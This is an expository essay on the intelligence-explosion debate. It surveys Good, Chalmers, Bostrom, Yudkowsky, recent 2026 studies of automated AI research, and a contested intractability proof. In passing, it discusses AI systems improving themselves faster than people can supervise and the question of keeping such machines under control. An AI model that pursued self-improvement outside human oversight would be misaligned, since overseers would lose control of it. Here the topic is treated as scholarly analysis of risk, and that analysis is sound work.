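# Does the difficulty of general intelligence undermine the intelligence explosion?

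## What an intelligence explosion is, and four ways general intelligence could be hard

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI faster and faster, until machines far exceed human ability. The idea rests on a feedback loop in which a machine intelligent enough to take over the work of designing AI produces a better machine, which is in turn a better designer. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether such a loop would keep accelerating or gradually stop. Many sceptics hold that general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, is too hard for the loop to start or continue. They mean different things by "hard", and these meanings count against different parts of the hypothesis.

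### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper is mostly about memory, meaning and artificial neural networks, and the case for an explosion takes up two sentences. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, the machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows.

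1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will do it better than any person.
3. Intelligence is something that machines can have more or less of, so "a better machine" means the same thing at every step.
4. The step repeats: each machine designs a better one, and the gains do not dwindle along the way.
5. Design is enough. Nothing besides intellectual work holds up the next machine for long.
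6. Therefore machine intelligence climbs at a growing pace and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good stated the second premise outright, predicted the first, and left readers to supply the other three. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that repetition is only implicit in Good's wording. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the claim most natural assuming there is one unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines.

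B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He gave no calculation for the factor of two. The factor matters because, if he was right, ultraintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often omit when they quote him.

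### Self-improvement without an explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found some definitions so broad that almost any technology would satisfy them, and others so narrow that AI would first have to automate its own development completely. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can just as well run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers. The term is therefore misleading in suggesting a lone program rewriting its own code.

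Such a loop can run without exploding. Suppose each round of research doubles the ability of AI systems, on some measure, and the first doubling takes a year. If the second takes two years and the third takes four, the systems keep improving, but more and more slowly. If every doubling takes a year, ability grows exponentially at a steady rate. If the second takes six months and the third takes three, improvement speeds up, and only this case can become an intelligence explosion.

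In the speeding-up case, growth can reach infinity in a finite time, as the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on computers, and their first two years of work double the speed of computers. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. Ord, who retells the example, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that some factor missing from the model takes over before then, and that the interesting question is how fast computers get first.

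All three cases are recursive self-improvement, so evidence that AI helps build AI does not show which case holds. Researchers were already using AI in 2016 to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and no intelligence explosion followed. The loop can also shift from one case to another as circumstances change, so a period of acceleration may not continue.

### Strong and weak claims

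Thorstad sets out the strong claim in order to reject it. In his formulation, the general intelligence of self-improving machines grows at an accelerating rate across several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and stops only after the machines control human destiny. Even rapid exponential growth may be too slow for this. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates have something faster in mind.

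Writers differ on how far machines must surpass humans in an intelligence explosion. Thorstad compares the machines with the average human, Good compares them with the cleverest, and Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, compare them with "biological humanity as a whole". These standards are very different, since a machine could outdo every living physicist individually and still be no match for the whole profession working together.

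The term "intelligence explosion" is also used for several weaker claims. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a period that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition doesn't require AI to reach any particular level of capability, so a feedback loop that sped up for a while and then levelled off could satisfy it. Ord describes an even weaker case, in which AI makes research ten times faster but doesn't otherwise change the shape of progress. The world would then make a decade of human-only progress every year, which he thinks would bring many of the same dangers.

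Other claims are about the wider world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, concerns a century of technological progress of every kind in a few years. Economists ask whether AI would make output grow faster. Thorstad separates this question from the strong claim and considers it contentious but worth taking seriously. Rapid progress inside AI companies would not settle the question because, as Cunningham and colleagues observe, AI could get much better at the narrow task of optimising AI research without getting much better at most paid work.

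So an objection that refutes the strong claim may not refute the weaker ones. Similarly, evidence for a weaker claim may barely support the strong one. A measured doubling in the speed of AI research would give some support to the claim about compressed years, but very little to the claim that machines will become a thousand times more intelligent than people.

### How developers make a frontier model

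Much of the disagreement is about what AI research involves, so here is an outline. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Each model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

The first stage is pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, and a training program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes many specialised chips weeks or months. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is poor at seeing tasks through.

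Reinforcement learning improves on that by having the model attempt problems, scoring the attempts with a grader, and strengthening whatever led to high scores. Automatic grading is easy in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer or run the code. Ord credits much of AI's recent progress to this kind of training and suspects that performance may level off in areas where no such check exists. Developers also build a harness around the model, ordinary software that gives it tools and lets it work through a long task step by step.

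Developers have no theory that predicts which methods will work best, so they find out by experiment. A researcher with an idea about the mix of training text, for example, writes the code, trains a small model, studies the result, works out what went wrong and tries again. Most ideas never reach a full-sized model. AI companies use computing power, or compute, in three ways. Training compute is used to train the final model, experiment compute to test ideas, and inference compute to run finished models, including any that are doing research themselves.

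A developer who wants a better model can use more training compute or find methods that get more out of the same amount. Methods have improved a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would come from such improvements alone, with the stock of chips held fixed.

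### Four kinds of difficulty

A difficulty delays an explosion if it postpones the start or slows the process but still lets the loop accelerate. It prevents one if the loop never accelerates for long, or stalls before machines get far above human ability. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, claim separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it comes, there is a good chance vastly superhuman AI will follow. Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good*, organism.earth). Nobody did, which counts against his timing but leaves open what would happen if someone built one.

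#### Building the first machine is hard

Threshold difficulty is the difficulty of building a human-level system in the first place. It bears on Good's first premise, that people will build the machine at all. Unless this difficulty is permanent, it only delays an explosion, because a self-improvement loop that starts in 2100 can accelerate as well as one that starts in 2030. A few sceptics think no computer could ever have general intelligence, which would make the difficulty permanent. The relevant threshold may also be lower than human level, because Good's argument requires only a machine that designs machines well, and such a machine might arrive before one that can do everything people do.

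#### There is no single quantity to raise

Good's third premise takes for granted that machines can be more or less intelligent overall. People who doubt this think of intelligence as a collection of separate abilities, or as something so bound up with particular tasks that an overall ranking means little. Ord, no opponent of the idea, concedes that researchers have no agreed conception of intelligence to measure. He adds that even an agreed ranking would not say how large the steps between machines are. Chess programs are his example. Their progress looks like a straight line in Elo points, the usual rating scale, and like exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, though the games are the same. (The choice of scale matters less for whether growth heads towards infinity at a finite date, since a quantity and its logarithm get there together.)

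If this objection succeeds, it rules out the explosion that Good described, because there is no general intelligence for machines to keep increasing. Runaway growth in particular abilities would still be possible. Many recent economic models track how efficiently AI uses compute, and Ord remarks that they describe an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A machine with unlimited compute might still do badly at work that nobody knows how to grade.

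#### Each improvement costs more than the last

Rising difficulty means that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Researchers can't make either discovery again, and the remaining ones are harder to find.

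This bears on the fourth premise, that the gains do not dwindle. Better AI increases research effort, but each improvement also requires more effort than the last. If research effort grows faster than the requirement, progress still accelerates and the explosion comes somewhat later. If the requirement grows faster, each improvement adds less research effort than the next one requires, and the feedback loop fades. Rising difficulty alone therefore doesn't settle whether an explosion would happen. But it does show that Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because, as Cunningham and colleagues argue, a machine that can fully replace human AI researchers does not guarantee an explosion.

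#### Thinking is not the only input

The fifth premise was that design is enough. Good himself expected the design of the first machine to proceed by "speculation, theory, and experiment", and experiments take equipment and time. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and compute for training, experiments and inference as possible bottlenecks, which are inputs that limit the whole process however fast the rest becomes. If AI can do nine tenths of the research but people must do the rest, the research can go only as fast as people do their part.

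Time itself may be a bottleneck. Ord estimates that one turn of the loop takes seconds for a change to the harness, months for a better pretraining method, and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. AI might greatly shorten each of these times, but he thinks it very unlikely that any could shrink to zero. A minimum time per turn would limit how fast progress could become. In the scenario he finds plausible, progress accelerates until it reaches a very fast exponential rate, stays there for a while, and then levels off as it nears some ceiling.

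Whether bottlenecks delay or prevent an explosion depends on whether anything relieves them. A shortage of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion, in which by definition nobody adds chips, but would only slow a broader explosion in which AI-driven growth paid for new chip factories. Tadepalli's model of the software version leaves out training and experiment compute, so, as he acknowledges, it cannot show whether either would block an explosion.

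### The main parties

The hypothesis's defenders include the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, who gave Good's argument its fullest philosophical statements in 2010 and 2014. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for a sudden explosion against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected slower and more widely shared progress. The institute published their exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Forethought builds economic models of the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, think the loop could overcome both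 diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

Among the sceptics, Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, doubted that machines would reach that level. François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. By that definition, high scores on familiar tasks are poor evidence of intelligence.

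METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research institute Epoch AI supply many of the measurements that both sides use. The economists who work with these measurements mostly take neither side. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to keep itself accelerating, though it seems to be strengthening. Tadepalli, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran simulations across the range of plausible values, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them.

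## The argument that difficulty does not prevent an explosion

Defenders of the hypothesis argue that better machines would be better at designing machines, and that this ability would grow at least as fast as the work gets harder. They rarely claim that general intelligence is easy to build or improve. Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form and identified the step he could not prove. Much of the case for an explosion, both before and since, consists of reasons to believe that step.

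### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
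2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the proviso "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops people or machines from using any ability they have to create intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers deliberately kept these limits loose. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Threshold difficulty could therefore delay the first human-level AI for generations without weakening his argument.

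Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a machine, he argues, and engineers will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce human behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he answered 26 commentaries and put less weight on evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, the creatures who ask about it will find that it evolved on theirs, so its appearance on Earth may be poor evidence that the process is easy.

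To get from AI to AI+, Chalmers relies on the premise that AI will be built by an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, since a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Frontier developers build their models by machine learning, so the premise looks safer now than it did when Chalmers wrote. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that every method has its limits. Chalmers replied that this step needs only a small, finite extension, and that he expects more intelligent systems to come up with new methods instead of extending one method all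 the way to superintelligence.

The last premise is Good's repeating step. Suppose, for example, that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, and that every machine can create another at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Intelligence then increases more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers gives a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require. His argument needs only one kind of machine that people can build and that continues the pattern for long enough.

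Chalmers's possible defeaters include disasters and resource shortages, which he calls situational, and unwillingness and deliberate prevention, which he calls motivational. He considers the motivational ones the most likely. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is not in its interest. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run down for lack of a resource such as energy, but he expects there to be enough energy for many generations of machines.

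The proviso narrows the argument considerably. A machine might be able to design a better one if it had enough chips to test its ideas. On one reading, the shortage of chips is a defeater, so Chalmers's conclusion could be true even if no explosion ever happens. He concedes in a footnote that the line between a defeater and a lack of ability is blurry, and that a resource limit could equally well count as a lack of ability. His argument is therefore mainly about whether intelligence can compound, and much less about whether anything besides intelligence would limit it.

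### Does better design keep pace with harder problems?

Chalmers's most important assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

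Chalmers argues for expecting the first pattern rather than the second by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their abilities was small on any scale that includes mice, but Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers infers that a 10 per cent gain in ability might well produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

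The comparison shows how much small differences between designers matter when they face the same problem. But each successive machine faces a harder problem than the last, because the easier improvements have already been made. A second Turing, for example, could not invent the computer again. To support the thesis, Chalmers would need evidence that designers' abilities grow faster than the difficulty of their problems, and one designer's success at one moment in history doesn't show that.

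McDermott raised the same doubt mathematically, pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require each step to be at least as large as the first. A series that met those definitions would reach superintelligence, which answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether any real series meets them. Chalmers agreed that he had no conclusive argument on this point. He thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

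A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks in Berkeley offered a useful parody of this reasoning. The parody defines a superteacher as someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody believes this conclusion, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the human brain would cause diminishing returns anyway. A defender can reply that machine designers, unlike teachers, can change the capacity of what they work on. This difference is real, but it is a fact about machines and doesn't follow from the form of the argument.

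Some critics deny that there is a single thing called intelligence, so Chalmers restates the argument without the word. His restatement assumes that one ability amplifies itself, such as programming, where better programmers can create systems that program better still. It also assumes that other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with it. If programming ability then explodes, so does scientific reasoning. This version does not need a definition of intelligence, but it still requires each gain in programming ability to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to create programmers. Thorstad does not find the support for proportionality particularly strong, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

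### Bostrom on resistance to improvement

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the problem as a fraction:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that people, other machines or the system itself put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain takes. Once a system does most of the work on its own improvement, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If the two rise in proportion and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead doubles every time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. For each doubling to take less time than the last, recalcitrance must fall, or optimisation power must grow faster than intelligence.

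Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low around the human level, partly because that level is not a special point for a machine. The brains of a dull person and a brilliant one are almost the same, even though the difference in ability seems enormous to people, so a machine might pass through the whole human range quickly. He also considered that a system might lack a single insight, and would jump from well below human ability to well above it once somebody found it. A system that had just learned to read with understanding could absorb whole libraries. Its owners, seeing how valuable it had become, could also buy much more hardware to run it.

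The idea about the human range has held up fairly well, at least in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. Reading and hardware seem less likely to cause a sudden jump, because developers didn't wait for human-level AI before using them. They have trained models on internet text for years, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. AI companies are also investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Both inputs can still grow, but less of the gain will remain when machines start improving themselves.

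### Yudkowsky and the evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the problem as one of investment. An AI uses mental work to improve itself, which increases its capacity for mental work, and it can use the added capacity to improve itself again. He asks how large the return is and how soon it arrives.

Yudkowsky illustrates the arithmetic with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. A small share of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without those, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately had averaged 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A tiny change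 in the return, or in the delay before it, therefore determined whether the reaction would fade, grow slowly enough for people to supervise, or grow too fast for them to do so. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could get large returns quickly by improving its own code and renting existing computers, without waiting years for new chip factories.

In the opposite view, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing, so reinvested work soon adds almost nothing. He replies that if returns had diminished that sharply, each major improvement in the brains of human ancestors should have taken perhaps ten times as long as the one before. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains also ended up only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's,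 not a hundred times, so the gains did not depend on exponentially growing hardware.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. If extra thinking had been of little further use to human ancestors, more efficient brains would have shrunk and done the same work with less energy, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient bulbs by spending less on lighting. Because brains grew instead, Yudkowsky concludes that better mental "software" had made additional "hardware" more valuable, and that more thinking still helped human ancestors survive and reproduce.

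Natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding of brains and without becoming much more effective over time. Yudkowsky imagines the same problem with the optimiser "folded in", so that every improvement also improves whatever is looking for the next one. He argues that if steady pressure from outside produced steady progress, a mind that supplies the pressure through its own ability should make accelerating progress. He sees no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just past the human level, and he sees plenty of room for improvement there, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

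The evolutionary record is evidence against the most extreme form of rising difficulty, but it is much weaker evidence for an explosion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over the period. Steady progress under stronger selection is what one would expect if each step were harder than the last, though it limits how much harder the steps could have become. Yudkowsky also expects improving AI by engineering to differ in difficulty from improving brains by evolution. Nothing evolved beyond the human level, so extending the trend past that level is a guess, though a reasonable one.

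Yudkowsky gives more space to the objection that the human advantage came from thresholds that a species can cross only once. People reached the Moon using knowledge that language and writing had allowed millions of them to build up over many centuries. If most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from crossing that threshold, a slightly better brain would not bring another gain of the same size. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist, but he doubts that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the important ones, and he suspects that humans may have gone only a small part of the way towards perfect communication. This is plausible, but future gains would then depend on particular things that machines can do and people can't, and not much on the general slope of the evolutionary curve.

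### What machines could do that human researchers cannot

A machine no cleverer than a good human researcher would still have some large advantages. Once a developer has trained one, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas each new human scientist takes decades to raise and educate. Processors carry out billions of steps a second, while a neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second. Engineers, or the machines themselves, could inspect and edit the program directly. A skill that one copy learned could in principle pass to all the others, and Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein sharing their thoughts.

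Chalmers argues that even if human minds were already close to the best possible design, faster and more numerous minds might come close to superintelligence. His example is a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Yudkowsky expects more from better algorithms than from speed alone, because the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons.

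Copying answers the proportionality problem better than Chalmers's appeal to Turing does. Suppose the next improvement in AI needs twice as much research as the last. A university system would have to find and train twice as many scientists, but an AI company could run twice as many copies of its AI. If the previous improvement had halved the computing that each copy needs, the company could do this on the same chips. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers almost by definition, so this part of the argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence.

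It remains uncertain whether the larger workforce would find the next doubling sooner than the smaller one found the last. Researchers duplicate one another's efforts, and some problems can only be solved in order. Copies of one model may be especially prone to the same mistakes and blind spots. Very fast researchers may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. However, an economist could measure some of these effects, but could hardly measure a 10 per cent gain in general intelligence.

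### The argument as of September 2026

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, build on the workforce version. They treat the feedback loop as a research workforce that grows with every improvement in AI. Earlier technologies also fed back into their own development, as when better chips ran better tools for designing chips. The group expects a stronger loop in AI because each advance would speed up a growing share of the research, and eventually all of it.

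They estimate the size of such a workforce from OpenAI's inference compute, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the authors treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that frontier companies employ now.

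The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more compute to run than today's systems. It also counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, including whatever the company uses to serve customers. Even a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers. A very large workforce is therefore credible if machines reach expert level, but the estimate doesn't measure how much 20 million researchers would discover if they had to share one company's experiment compute.

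The authors are fairly optimistic that diminishing returns would not stop the loop, because most of the available estimates of r, the returns to research effort, lie above the level at which progress would accelerate. They calculate that if r stayed near the middle of those estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, each doubling of software quality after full automation would take about 76 per cent as long as the previous one. Progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

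They are less confident about other obstacles. They find the evidence on experiment compute mixed. Data may be a minor problem in AI research, where systems can test a change and see the result, but a serious one in biology, where feedback is slow and expensive. For tasks that resist automation, they can cite a theoretical model in which sufficiently rapid automation still leads to an explosion, but no measurements of which tasks will resist it. They also know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress. Training runs, for example, can take three months or more. Repeatedly improving one model after its main training might avoid this delay, but they don't know how much it would help.

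Their calculation also treats a gain in capability as equivalent to a proportionate gain in the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Many mediocre researchers may be unable to do the work of one genius, in which case more capable machines would add more than the calculation allows. But the estimates of r may be too high, because they come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have been due to bigger computers. Economists have tested the underlying equations only on growth of a few per cent a year. The authors also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, since computation has physical limits.

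Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a coherent path to an explosion that is consistent with what is known, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold. They claim only that the gains might compound, whereas Good was certain. Better data could overturn the evidence they rely on.

### Patel's case for superintelligence by 2030

The podcast host and essayist Dwarkesh Patel offered a bolder version. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 at the latest. In Chalmers's terms, this forecast reaches only the border of AI+, far short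 of AI++.

Patel bases the forecast partly on signs that AI is already speeding up work at AI companies, and partly on AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he takes as a preview. He argues that AI research depends mostly on persistence and on combining ideas from neighbouring fields, and seldom needs deep new theory. His example is the transformer, the network design published in 2017 that underlies today's language models. Many researchers had already worked on its central mechanism, and Patel reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier.

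If that is right, a tireless searcher would have found the transformer sooner. How much this adds to the case for an explosion depends on the discoveries that follow. If each discovery depends on the one before it, finding each of them early would save more and more time. But if researchers have just overlooked a limited stock of ideas, AI would use up that stock in one burst, and later ideas would be as hard to find as ever. The transformer's history is consistent with both possibilities.

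In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and has seen nothing like the ability Patel described. Patel largely agrees with him about current systems. He says they are worse than people at almost everything, and that a model that can solve a famous open problem in mathematics still can't edit Patel's videos. But he argues that a machine can be narrow and still be good at AI research, and that such a machine could produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. By the end of that year, he argues, AI systems would be general in the way that people are.

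Cindy Wu objected that Patel had skipped the hard part. Before a machine can raise a score, someone has to define a score that reflects real ability and that the machine can't cheat on, and then produce the data and practice tasks. Patel replied that good measures already exist. One is how accurately a model predicts unseen text, and another could be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images and for text in general.

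On data, Patel cites a study he paid for, in which Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text, which AI researchers can work on without experts in other subjects. This is a good reply to Wu's objection for pretraining. The objection is stronger for the later stages of training, where somebody has to decide what counts as good legal advice or a well-edited video, and public pretraining datasets provide little evidence about that.

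The proportionality problem also applies to Patel's compressed year. Between GPT-3 and GPT-6, developers improved their methods and also used far more computing power. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to make up for the missing hardware growth with better methods alone, and they would have to find those methods in a field that many human researchers had already searched. Millions of tireless researchers might manage it. Patel's examples make that easier to imagine, but they don't measure how quickly the remaining ideas get harder to find.

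Well-informed people still disagree about the odds. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, who is more sceptical, put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower one was high enough to call for a serious plan.

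## The argument that human-level general intelligence is too hard to build soon

Chalmers's argument requires that someone eventually build a human-level machine, even if it takes a long time. Erdil expects full automation around 2040, and other sceptics expect it much later or never. Some argue from mathematics, some from how rarely general intelligence has evolved, and some from abilities that today's systems lack. Only the mathematical arguments, if correct, would rule out such a machine permanently.

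### A proposed proof that learning is too slow

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable, roughly, when the time needed to solve it grows so quickly with its size that no realistic computer could handle large cases. They conclude that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

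The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples at will from a probability distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, of situations paired with what people did in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves in a human-like way in new situations slightly more often than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in a rebuttal called *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the condition formally. With most of the symbols put into words, the program must satisfy

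$$\text{success rate} \ge \frac{\text{number of human-like behaviours}}{\text{number of possible behaviours}} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the situation, and the success rate is the probability that the program's behaviour in a new situation counts as human-like. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks behaviours at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get larger, though no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$. Dr Ingenia's method is also allowed to fail most of the time. These are very weak requirements, so if meeting them is intractable, convincingly imitating a person must be too.

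Van Rooij and colleagues link Dr Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already know to be hard. A solver receives bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The solver must work out which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast way of learning from examples, the solver could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program predicted the labels appreciably better than chance. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, and hardly any computer scientist believes a quick solution exists.

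The problem is that $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal set-up, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy points out that a method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, whose labels could come from a cryptographic function. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can use. For example, a record of chess games follows the rules of chess. The proof establishes only that no fast method learns every learnable pattern, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s.

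Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also make learning to label ImageNet intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would apply even to telling bright pictures from dark ones. A summary of a talk by van Rooij, published on Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site about language and literature, includes the proviso that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Practical machine learning depends on such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images.

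A better proof may be possible, but it would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that the unlearnable patterns occur in it naturally. One might argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and use pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier, and removing them makes the problem artificial. He claims to have shown only that the question is open, not that human-like AI is tractable.

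Even a repaired theorem would not rule out an intelligence explosion. Good's argument needs a machine that designs better machines, whether or not it behaves like a person, so a decoy that could do AI research would be enough.

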